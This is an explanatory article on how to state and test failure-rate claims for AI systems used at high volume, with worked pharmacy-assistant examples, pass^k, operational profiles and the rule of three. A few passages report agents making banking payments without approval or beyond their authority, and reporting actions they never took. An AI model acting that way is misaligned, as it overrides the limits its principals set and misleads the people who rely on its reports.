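# Stating and Checking Reliability Claims for AI Used at High Volume

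## What a reliability claim says and why volume matters

A reliability claim states how often a system fails to do its job under stated conditions. Engineers have long made such claims about brakes and aircraft engines, and developers now make them about AI systems such as medical chatbots and self-driving cars. The claim is often a single percentage, such as 99.99% of answers being correct, but the number of failures also depends on how much the system is used. At that rate, a system that answers a hundred questions a day gives about one wrong answer every hundred days, while one that answers two million a day gives about 200 wrong answers daily.

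Large volumes are now normal. OpenAI reported in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 300 million people a week bring health-related questions to its chatbot, ChatGPT.

A percentage alone is also an incomplete claim. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply the methods of reliability engineering to AI and require any claim to define failure, describe the conditions of use, and provide documented evidence. Average accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, measures what a system can do but does not establish how dependably it will work over months of real use.

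### The basic terms

A *failure* is an output or action that breaks a criterion written down before counting began. For an assistant that answers questions about medicines, the criterion might be that no answer gives a dose outside the range on the drug's official label. Without a written criterion, two people can count different numbers of failures in the same records without either being wrong.

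A *demand* is one request for the system to do its job, such as a question, a task or a trip. *Exposure* is the amount of use over which failures are counted, measured in demands, users, hours or miles. The *failure count* is the number of failures across the whole deployment in a stated period. The *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by exposure. For example, "200 failures yesterday" is a count, and "200 failures in 2,000,000 answers" is a rate of 1 in 10,000.

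People often confuse failure counts with failure rates, usually because nobody recorded how much the system was used. News stories about chatbots that gave bad advice provide failures but no denominator, so Pan and colleagues use them to classify causes but do not compute rates from them. To show why the difference matters, they use records from California, where companies testing driverless cars report each time a car leaves autonomous mode. The data cover 479 such events at four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. Ranking the companies by total events gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile.

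*Severity* is how much harm a failure does when it happens. Two failures are *independent* if knowing about one doesn't help predict the other, as with typing errors by two clerks in different towns. *Correlated failures* occur together more often than independent failures with the same rates would. Failures in copies of one AI model are rarely independent, because the copies run the same software and a single faulty update reaches all of them.

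An average success rate does not show how serious failures are or whether they recur on the same tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* about AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of several steps. Accuracy does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files, or an agent that fails on the same tasks every time from one that fails at random. To measure the second difference, they run each task five times and score it as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half has an average score of 1, while an agent that solves every task half the time scores 0 in the long run. Both are 50% accurate, but users of the consistent agent can learn which tasks not to give it.

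### From a rate to a number of failures

Let *p* be the probability that a single demand ends in failure, and *N* the number of demands. If the demands are independent, two formulas link the rate to what an operator will see:

expected number of failures = *Np*

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The expected number of failures is an average over many periods of the same length, and it grows in proportion to volume. Each demand succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If demands are independent, all *N* succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the results are as follows.

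| Demands (*N*) | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 2,000,000 | 200 | practically 100% |

Someone who asks a hundred questions will probably never see a failure and may fairly call the system reliable, but the operator handles two million questions a day and sees failures daily. The middle row shows a 37% chance of no failures in 10,000 demands, so "1 in 10,000" does not mean, contrary to a common misreading, that every 10,000 demands will include one.

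*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the expected-count formula to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It describes giving a model the same prompts many times, estimating *p* from the responses, and multiplying by the expected volume of queries. Models with comparable benchmark scores can differ by a factor of ten or more in expected failures. For example, scores of 99.9% and 99.99% look similar in a table of results, but at two million demands a day they mean 2,000 failures and 200. The estimate of *p* is itself uncertain, and a careful claim expresses that uncertainty as a confidence bound. This is a limit computed from the test data by a method that covers the true value in, say, 95% of repetitions.

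The formula for the expected number of failures, *Np*, holds even if failures cluster, provided *p* is the average over all demands. The formula for the chance of at least one failure assumes independence, and clustering can change that chance completely. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of getting all of its 2,000,000 answers wrong, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and its expected number of failures is 200 a day, as in the bottom row of the table. But it has no failures on almost every day, and two million failures on one day about every 27 years.

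### Two pharmacy assistants

A less extreme example, also invented, combines rate, count, severity and correlation. A pharmacy assistant answers 2,000,000 questions a day from patients and staff about doses, side effects and which medicines are safe to combine. Real volumes can be much higher. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) puts the number of people who ask ChatGPT healthcare questions at more than 40 million a day. Two versions of the pharmacy assistant are on the market.

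System A fails once in 10,000 answers, which makes 200 failures a day. They are scattered: no day, place or type of question has more than chance would give it. One failure in 1,000 is serious, meaning here that it could put a patient in hospital. (Real schemes sort harm into several severity classes; two are enough for the example.)

System B fails once in 20,000 answers, or 100 times a day on average. But half of the year's failures happen on one day, when a faulty update makes the assistant misread a table of doses. Engineers call a single fault that produces many failures a common cause. One in 100 of B's failures is serious.

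| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate over the year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Failures on an average day | 200 | 100 |
| Failures in a year | 73,000 | 36,500 |
| Failures on the worst day | about 240 | 18,250 |
| Share of failures that are serious | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Serious failures in a year | 73 | 365 |
| Serious failures per question | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million |

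B has half the failure rate and half the total failures of A, but five times as many serious failures and a worst day about 75 times as bad. A's worst day is only slightly above its average because independent failures even out over large numbers. With a mean of 200 failures a day, the highest daily total in a year is around 240.

B's average failure rate doesn't match its rate on any day of the year. On 364 days it produces about 50 failures a day, a rate of roughly 1 in 40,000, which is a quarter of A's rate. On the remaining day the rate is about 1 in 110. A tester who samples B's answers on an ordinary day will correctly measure 1 in 40,000 but miss half of the year's failures.

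The example treats severity and bunching separately because a system can have either without the other. Studies of language models measure both. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) gives the expected number of errors per million queries above each of six severity thresholds, whereas most evaluations would give one error rate. At a threshold that the paper treats as catastrophic, the models range from about 3,000 errors per million queries to about 60,000. A language model judged the answers to the paper's own test questions, so these figures are not forecasts for any real service. The format can still be used for one, and it lets a reader see how quickly error counts fall as severity increases.

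Failures can also cluster by question rather than by day. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on clinical questions and found that the dangerous errors were concentrated in a small subset of the questions. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, and 33 made a high-risk error on it. For a patient with that question, the average failure rate understates the risk, and a second opinion from another model would very likely be wrong too.

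### Which number answers whose question

A buyer choosing between A and B normally starts with the failure rate, which is sensible because they can multiply it by their own volume to estimate how many failures to expect. A pharmacy chain that gets 50,000 questions a day can expect 5 failures a day from A and 2.5 from B. If every failure costs about the same to fix, B halves the total cost of fixing failures.

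Hospital planners deciding how many people to keep on call need to know how bad the worst day could be, which an annual average doesn't show. Suppose their hospital group accounts for 1% of the assistant's traffic, and a pharmacist needs ten minutes to trace and correct each wrong answer. With A, there are two failures on a typical day and rarely more than seven, so one pharmacist can correct them in an afternoon. With B, there is one failure every two days for most of the year, and then about 180 in a single day. Correcting those takes some 30 hours of urgent work, and every other hospital that uses B is looking for extra pharmacists at the same time.

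A regulator is responsible for the whole population and will ask how many people are seriously harmed in a year. At 730 million questions a year, that is 73 people with A and 365 with B, although B's rate of 1 in 2 million sounds negligible.

The relevant number for a patient is their own risk. Someone who asks one question a week for a year has about a 0.5% chance of getting at least one wrong answer from A, and about half that from B. But the risk of a serious failure over the year is higher with B, at roughly 1 in 38,000, compared with 1 in 190,000 with A. A patient can't tell from any yearly figure whether today is the day of the faulty update.

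Each of these people is using a correct number, and more arithmetic won't make their answers agree. Choosing between A and B requires judging how much worse a serious failure is than an ordinary one. B has 36,792 fewer ordinary failures a year than A but 292 more serious ones, so the two are equally good if one serious failure is as bad as 126 ordinary ones. Anyone who thinks a hospital admission is worse than 126 harmless mistakes should prefer A, even before considering the bad day. Pan and colleagues suggest a similar calculation when they measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. Rabanser and colleagues use the same product for their safety score, but they leave that score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still average well.

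Published claims seldom supply all of these numbers. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI, whose chatbot handles billions of health messages each week, reported that the share of health responses flagged for one or more possible factual errors had fallen by 71% in two months. The claim's strength is that it rests on live use rather than a benchmark, but it gives only a relative change. If the system gives two billion health responses a week, a 71% drop would cut the weekly number of flagged responses from 20 million to 5.8 million if the starting rate was 1 in 100, but from 20,000 to 5,800 if it was 1 in 100,000. OpenAI gave no starting rate or count, and it did not sort the flagged issues by severity or say whether they came in bursts. The flags mark possible errors that automated monitors picked out, not confirmed failures. A buyer can conclude that newer responses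 draw fewer flags than older ones did, but the hospital planner, the regulator and the patient cannot use the claim to answer their questions.

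## Defining the failure, the unit of use and the conditions

Anyone who writes a reliability claim has to decide what to count before collecting data. Pan and colleagues require a failure definition, documented evidence and a description of the conditions of use, which they call the operating envelope. The envelope covers who the users are, what they ask for, which tools the system relies on, how far these may drift, and whether anyone is trying to trick the system. The evidence combines tests before release with monitoring afterwards, and it expires when the system changes. A developer who replaces the model, rewrites its instructions or connects a new database has to retest whatever the change affects.

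The claim has to cover the whole system, because a failure can occur even when every part seems to work. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

They write up these requirements as a one-page "reliability case", using California's driverless-car records as the example. Such a case for the pharmacy assistant might read as follows.

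| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Answer questions about doses, side effects and combinations of medicines |
| Operating envelope | Patients and pharmacy staff in one country, writing in English about licensed medicines |
| Failure definition | A dose outside the official label's range, a missed dangerous combination, or a citation that does not support the answer |
| Measure | Failures per question, in each severity class |
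| Evidence | Test questions before release, then weekly checks by pharmacists on a random sample of live answers |
| Limits and renewal | No claim about newborns; retest after any change to the model, its instructions or the drug database |

The envelope should also name the scaffold, the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran the same model with four scaffolds on τ-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. Changing the scaffold moved the score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed the ranking of models. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap on 39 tasks that involve reproducing published scientific results. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of them with one scaffold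 and 51.3% with another.

### Hard cases

Suppose an airline's agent makes the booking change that a customer asked for but skips the identity check. The customer is satisfied, but the same omission could let a stranger change someone else's booking. Rabanser and colleagues, who use this example, count the skipped check as a violation even though it did no harm.

The definition of failure can change results a great deal. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs by three models on τ-bench and found that between 27% and 78% of the runs scored as successes contained a violation, such as breaking a company policy, misstating it, or reporting an action the agent never took. When those runs were not counted as successes, no model succeeded in all four attempts on more than 24% of tasks. These percentages are rough, because a language model made most of the judgments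 and a manual review of 131 cases found faults in the benchmark.

Banking offers a clearer test, because the records show whether a payment had approval. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, gave four recent models 50 simulated banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. On nine tasks that required approval, the agents went ahead in 255 attempts, and in 41 of these they either lacked approval or used the wrong amount. In one case, Gemini 4 Argon read that its request was still pending and transferred $51,800 when it had authority for only $43,650. Five of the 41 were payments $20.47 below the approved amount. A bank may well care less about those, but it should still count them, in a lower severity class. If it drops them from its definition of failure after seeing the results, nobody can compare its failure rate with last year's.

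Refusals are harder to classify. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and declines or passes the question to a person. This makes sense for a pharmacy assistant, since an invented dose is worse than no dose, but if every refusal is a success, a system that refuses everything has a perfect record. The operator can avoid this by listing beforehand the requests the system ought to handle, counting only refusals of those requests as failures, and publishing the refusal rate next to the failure rate. The operator also needs to decide beforehand how to count unfinished work. The agent reached the right main decision in 574 of Rupawalla's single-turn attempts, but in 173 of those (30%) it did not complete the actions that the decision called for.

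A wrong answer that the user catches is still a failure, because the output did not meet the criterion, even if the user prevented the harm. An operator who counts only uncaught errors is partly measuring how alert users are, and the measured failure rate will rise if users come to trust the system and stop checking. It is better to count every wrong output and report separately what share people caught before it took effect. Both numbers matter to a buyer. Rabanser and colleagues note that human review has let coding assistants spread despite imperfect reliability, and that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful under review but unacceptable on its own.

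Finally, an answer can be correct even though its cited source does not support it. Pan and colleagues would call this a failure, since they require conclusions to rest on checked sources and sound reasoning. The reasoning is difficult to check, because a model's written explanation may be an after-the-fact account of how it reached the answer. Citations are easier to check, because a checker can open the leaflet and see whether the dose is there. It is practical to count wrong answers and unsupported citations separately, since a pharmacist who uses the citations to verify doses needs both counts.

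Even a good definition of failure is of little use if the check for it is poor. Zhang and colleagues found an automatic scorer that gave 0.987 both to a correct set of trade records and to an invented set, because it scored the format and the agent's own account of its work. Answer keys can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

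### Choosing the unit

Industrial engineers have long used two units. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, limits dangerous failures *per demand* for equipment that needs to act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown valve. For equipment that acts more often or runs continuously, such as an electronic speed control, it limits dangerous failures *per hour*.

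Counting failures per demand suits systems whose occasions for failure are separate and easy to count, such as a chatbot answering questions. If a system runs continuously, like software that monitors a patient's heart rhythm overnight, failures per hour is a better measure. Driverless cars also run continuously, but their developers usually count miles.

Counting failures per question and per hour can give opposite impressions of one system. The standard's strictest level for rarely used equipment allows between one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands and one in 10,000. System A, the better of the two pharmacy assistants, has one serious failure in 10 million questions, a rate 100 times lower than the bottom of that range. But at two million questions a day, that is one serious failure every five days. The loosest limit for continuous equipment is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours,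 or about 11 years, and System A's rate is more than 800 times that limit. The standard sets these limits for a single installation, not for a service with millions of users, so System A has not failed any official test.

The size of a demand also matters. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step and the steps are independent, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A developer could truthfully advertise this agent as "99% reliable" per step, even though it fails most 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent would need a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step.

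*GraphFlow* (2026) applies this arithmetic to a measured rate. In a pilot, software successfully created orders in an electronic health record in 97.08% of attempts. If failures were independent, a workflow with five such calls would succeed about 86% of the time, and one with ten about 74%. Real workflows can do better or worse. Retries and human help prevent some failures, and shared outages also change the result. If 1% of tasks hit an outage that breaks every step, and nothing else goes wrong, each step fails 1% of the time but 99% of tasks succeed, however many steps they have. A developer should therefore measure whole tasks where possible instead of multiplying step rates.

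The unit can also be a user or a message, and OpenAI publishes figures for both. System A's failure rate is 1 in 10,000 per question but about 1 in 1,000 per conversation of ten questions. Both rates are correct, so readers can't tell which one a claim means if it omits the unit.

### Success on every attempt

Average success doesn't tell a returning user whether a task that worked today will work tomorrow. *All-of-k success*, which researchers usually write as pass^k, is the chance that a system succeeds in every one of *k* attempts at the same task. If a system succeeds in *c* of *n* test attempts at a task, the estimate is

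all-of-*k* success = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. Six successes in eight attempts give 15 all-successful pairs out of 28, so all-of-2 success is 54%. The tester then averages over tasks. As Rupawalla notes, this predicts new attempts only if attempts at a given task are independent and the set-up stays the same.

Rupawalla's results on 25 tasks with several rounds of conversation show how much the choice of measure matters.

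| Model | Average success | All eight attempts succeed | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 8% | 72% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 20% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 4% | 76% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 0% | 88% |

Opus has the highest average success rate, Sol has the highest rate of repeated success, and Grok solves the most tasks at least once. If Sol had a 42.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row on only 0.1% of them. It does so on 20% because its successes are concentrated on particular tasks. With only 25 tasks, each one accounts for four percentage points, and the differences in average success are too small to rank the models.

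A larger test shows the same pattern. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, with 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%. But Opus 5 succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of tasks and Kimi-K3 on only 17.6%.

The average is the right measure when many people each make one request, because it gives the expected number of failures. All-of-*k* suits a user who repeats the same job, such as a firm with a weekly payroll, and *k* should match the number of repeats that matter to that user. All-of-*k* is not useful for a whole deployment, where at least one failure is practically certain.

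### The mix of demands

A failure rate also depends on what people ask for. An *operational profile* lists the kinds of demand that a system meets in real use and the share of each. The idea comes from software reliability engineering, where John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories set out the method in the early 1990s. Testers who follow it sample each kind of demand in proportion to its use, or else weight their results afterwards:

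overall failure rate = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Here *w* is the share of demands of each kind and *f* is the failure rate on that kind.

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) asked three models to read the official hazard statements for chemicals from images of web pages. The smallest, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, made no errors in 20 runs on substances with one statement, but failed in 30 of 70 runs (43%) on substances with several.

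| Mix of demands | Calculation | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% one statement, 80% several | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.43 | 34% |
| 80% one statement, 20% several | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.43 | 9% |

The model is identical in both rows, and a seller could quote either figure. The 43% is uncertain because all 30 failures came from three of the seven substances, on which the model failed every time. An operator also could not sort incoming requests into these categories, because nobody knows how many hazard statements a substance has until someone has answered the question. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sorting by something visible in the request instead, such as the size of the molecule.

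The mix of tasks can also decide which system is better. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 80.7% of retail tasks and 50.0% of travel-booking tasks, while GPT-5.4 scored 76.3% and 68.1%. On these figures, a company with only those two kinds of work would do better with Opus 5 if retail makes up more than about 81% of its requests, and with GPT-5.4 otherwise. The retail gap is within the margin of error, so the true threshold could be quite different. The published overall averages give five business areas roughly equal weight, which few companies' workloads would match.

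Operators seldom know their profile exactly. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed theirs instead of measuring it. When they let the share of one-statement substances vary between 5% and 35%, the range of estimated failure rates for a system combining all three models widened by almost half.

The difficulty may be greater for a general-purpose agent. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical definition of reliability does not yet apply to these agents, because they can encounter any website, tool or instruction, and their software and data keep changing. Pan and colleagues are more confident that established methods will work once operators keep better records. The disagreement matters less for a narrow service, because a pharmacy, for example, can list the kinds of question it receives. The maker of a general assistant can at best make claims about the kinds of task it names.

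### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Since they could not estimate a classical failure rate for general agents, Rabanser and colleagues measured four properties that engineers look for in aircraft, reactors and cars:

- *Consistency* is whether repeated runs of the same task turn out alike.
- *Robustness* is whether the agent copes with faults and rewordings.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
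- *Safety* is how often it breaks rules and how bad the consequences are.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark was the 26 τ-bench airline tasks left after they dropped the faulty ones. The other was GAIA, whose 165 tasks involve web research and handling files. Besides repeating each task, they reworded it five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, changed data formats, and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was.

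Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Some parts of reliability improved more than others. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence came closer to their actual success rate. But they did not consistently get better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some had trouble when the researchers rephrased a request.

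Part of the gap between the two trends comes from the different scales used for accuracy and reliability. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent already scores 0.92 for robustness, which leaves little room to improve, because that measure compares an agent's accuracy under disturbance with its own normal accuracy. An agent that nearly always fails also counts as consistent. The scores for individual properties are therefore more informative than the distance between the two trend lines.

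Reliability still lagged behind accuracy after a substantial revision. The original consistency formula wrongly scored any task with mixed results as 0, whereas the corrected formula gives 0.36 for four successes in five runs. The team also added newer models and closed several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

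A reviewer on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, assessed the earlier version, which covered 14 models. The reviewer questioned weighting very different properties equally, relying on agents' own statements of confidence, and using one AI system to judge the harm done by another. The reviewer still accepted the main result and called it significant.

The strongest qualification comes from Nadgir and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers. They ran five OpenAI models repeatedly on the scientific tasks, where the average success rate was 93%, and found that the more accurate agents were also more consistent. Five agents are a small sample, and the relationship is partly arithmetic, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. Still, the result suggests that the gap narrows on tasks that agents have nearly mastered. The agents'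 predictability remained poor despite their high accuracy. Their stated confidence averaged only 32% and distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing.

Later work has kept the measurements but dropped the single score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting each measure separately and setting a minimum for each before testing, so that a good result on one cannot hide a bad result on another.

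## How much testing a stated failure rate needs

Suppose the maker of a new pharmacy assistant wants to claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 20,000. Testers draw questions at random from the expected mix, and pharmacists check the answers. Finding no failures in 20,000 answers isn't enough, since a system with exactly that rate would still produce that result 37% of the time. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proves that 1/*p* trials are often too few to distinguish a car with an accident probability of *p* per trial from one that never has an accident.

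### The rule of three

As before, *n* independent demands with failure probability *p* all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who sees no failures can rule out any rate that would have made such a clean result unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the highest rate left standing solves

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

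*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The *rule of three* puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* independent tests without a failure. Supporting a claimed failure rate of *p* at that confidence level therefore takes about 3/*p* independent tests without a failure. The last column below is based on a pharmacist checking one answer a minute for 1,700 hours a year.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free tests needed | Checking time |
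|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 29 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 29,000 years |

If the true failure rate is worse than the claimed rate, a test of this length will find no failures less than 5% of the time. The probability that this assistant meets the claim after passing the test also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

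Good systems also often fail a zero-failure test. An assistant with a true rate of 1 in 40,000, half the claimed rate, gets through 60,000 questions without a failure only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 270,000. So a single failure in 60,000 questions means that the testers haven't yet supported the claim of 1 in 20,000, not that they have refuted it.

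### Intervals when some tests fail

The same reasoning works when the testers do see failures. The upper bound is the rate at which a result as good as theirs, or better, would have a 5% chance. For one failure, that means adding the chance of none to the chance of exactly one:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.05

The solution is *np* ≈ 4.74, so a claimed failure rate of 1 in 20,000 now needs about 95,000 tests. Such bounds are called *exact binomial* because they are calculated directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures in *n* independent tests.

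When failures are rare and tests are many, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same bounds with simpler calculations. It depends only on the expected number of failures, *μ* = *np*, and the chance of exactly *k* failures is e^(−*μ*) *μ*^*k* / *k*!. It also suits exposure measured in miles or hours, which has no separate demands to count. The middle column below gives the 95% upper bound on *μ*. Dividing that bound by the number of tests gives the upper bound on the failure rate.

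| Failures seen | Upper bound on expected failures | Tests needed to claim 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 126,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 210,000 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 339,000 |

A longer test that allows some failures is less likely to reject a good system. The assistant with a true rate of 1 in 40,000 has a 77% chance of ten or fewer failures in 339,000 questions.

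Readers often want a range rather than a ceiling. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For 3 failures in 10,000 answers, the Poisson interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 failures per 10,000. The textbook shortcut of taking the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root gives −0.4 to 6.4. This shortcut doesn't suit small counts, because here the lower end is impossible and the upper end is too low.

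Testers have to fix the length of the test in advance. Suppose they plan 60,000 questions, see one failure, and then continue to 95,000 in the hope of seeing no more. A system that fails at exactly 1 in 20,000 now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it more.

Fixing the fault and continuing the test is worse, because the earlier evidence doesn't apply to the changed system. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* applies this even to a code change made after 30 billion miles of test driving.

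### Rates too low for testing alone

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before chatbots, because their target for the most dangerous failures is about one in a billion per flight hour. Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, worked out what this means for testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years to produce one failure, which is too few for a good estimate.

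Projecting how the failure rate will fall as developers remove bugs may not save testing time. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that pace continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

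The time between failures grows during testing because the bugs that cause most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give an example from tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

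They also put the limit in a form that needs no confidence level. Assume a constant failure rate, and an observer with no prior opinion about what it is. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000 hours. The observer can be 95% sure of avoiding a failure only for the next 53 hours. Establishing an even chance of lasting a billion hours takes a billion hours without a failure, unless the observer starts with strong reasons for confidence. In one example, someone who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of lasting a million must have been almost that confident in the system before testing. The next section discusses where such prior evidence could come from.

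Butler and Finelli described an exception to this argument. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so even a short flight contains a huge number of chances to fail. If a system received one input a day and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli doubted that this would help with real-time control systems, because the job sets their speed.

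AI assistants come closer to the exception, since an operator can run thousands of copies on stored questions at the same time, but checking the answers is harder to speed up. Butler and Finelli note that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it, and a pharmacist would need a whole career to check three million open-ended answers about drug interactions. An automatic checker avoids that work but weakens the claim if it misses failures. If it catches only half of them, *n* tests with no detected failures support an upper bound of 6/*n* on the failure rate, instead of 3/*n*.

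*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the IEC 61508 standard highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest safety level, but that another part of the standard accepts that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

Very reliable systems can still exist. Littlewood and Strigini point to telephone switches in the American Bell system, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. The evidence came from operating very many copies after release. It described past performance, and a large outage in January 1990 broke the record.

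### The 275 million miles

The best-known use of the rule of three is in testing driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that the fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

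The distance depends heavily on the kind of failure and on how much the developer wants to show.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| No worse than people, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
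| 20% better than people | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The third row uses the margin of error for a count, which is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate when there are *x* failures. A margin of 20% therefore requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The last row is for a test with 80% power, meaning it has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if the fleet really is 20% better. Accepting a 50% chance reduces the distance to 5 billion miles.

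*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the 5 billion figure, like similar figures from Mobileye and Volvo, relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is right, but correcting the figure with exact Poisson bounds raises it to roughly 6.4 billion. The 275 million figure is unaffected because Kalra and Paddock derived it from the binomial distribution. Bayesian methods don't make the larger claims practical to test either. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) compared several sets of starting beliefs with the classical method for a fleet that had already had 43 deaths, and all of them required a prohibitive distance.

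Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars, and a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asked why. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day for 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet of that size would already be in public use, so this would not be testing before release.

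Ten years later, one fleet has driven the shortest of these distances for deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reported in October that the fleet was adding 50 million miles a quarter. At that rate, it would have passed 275 million in July.

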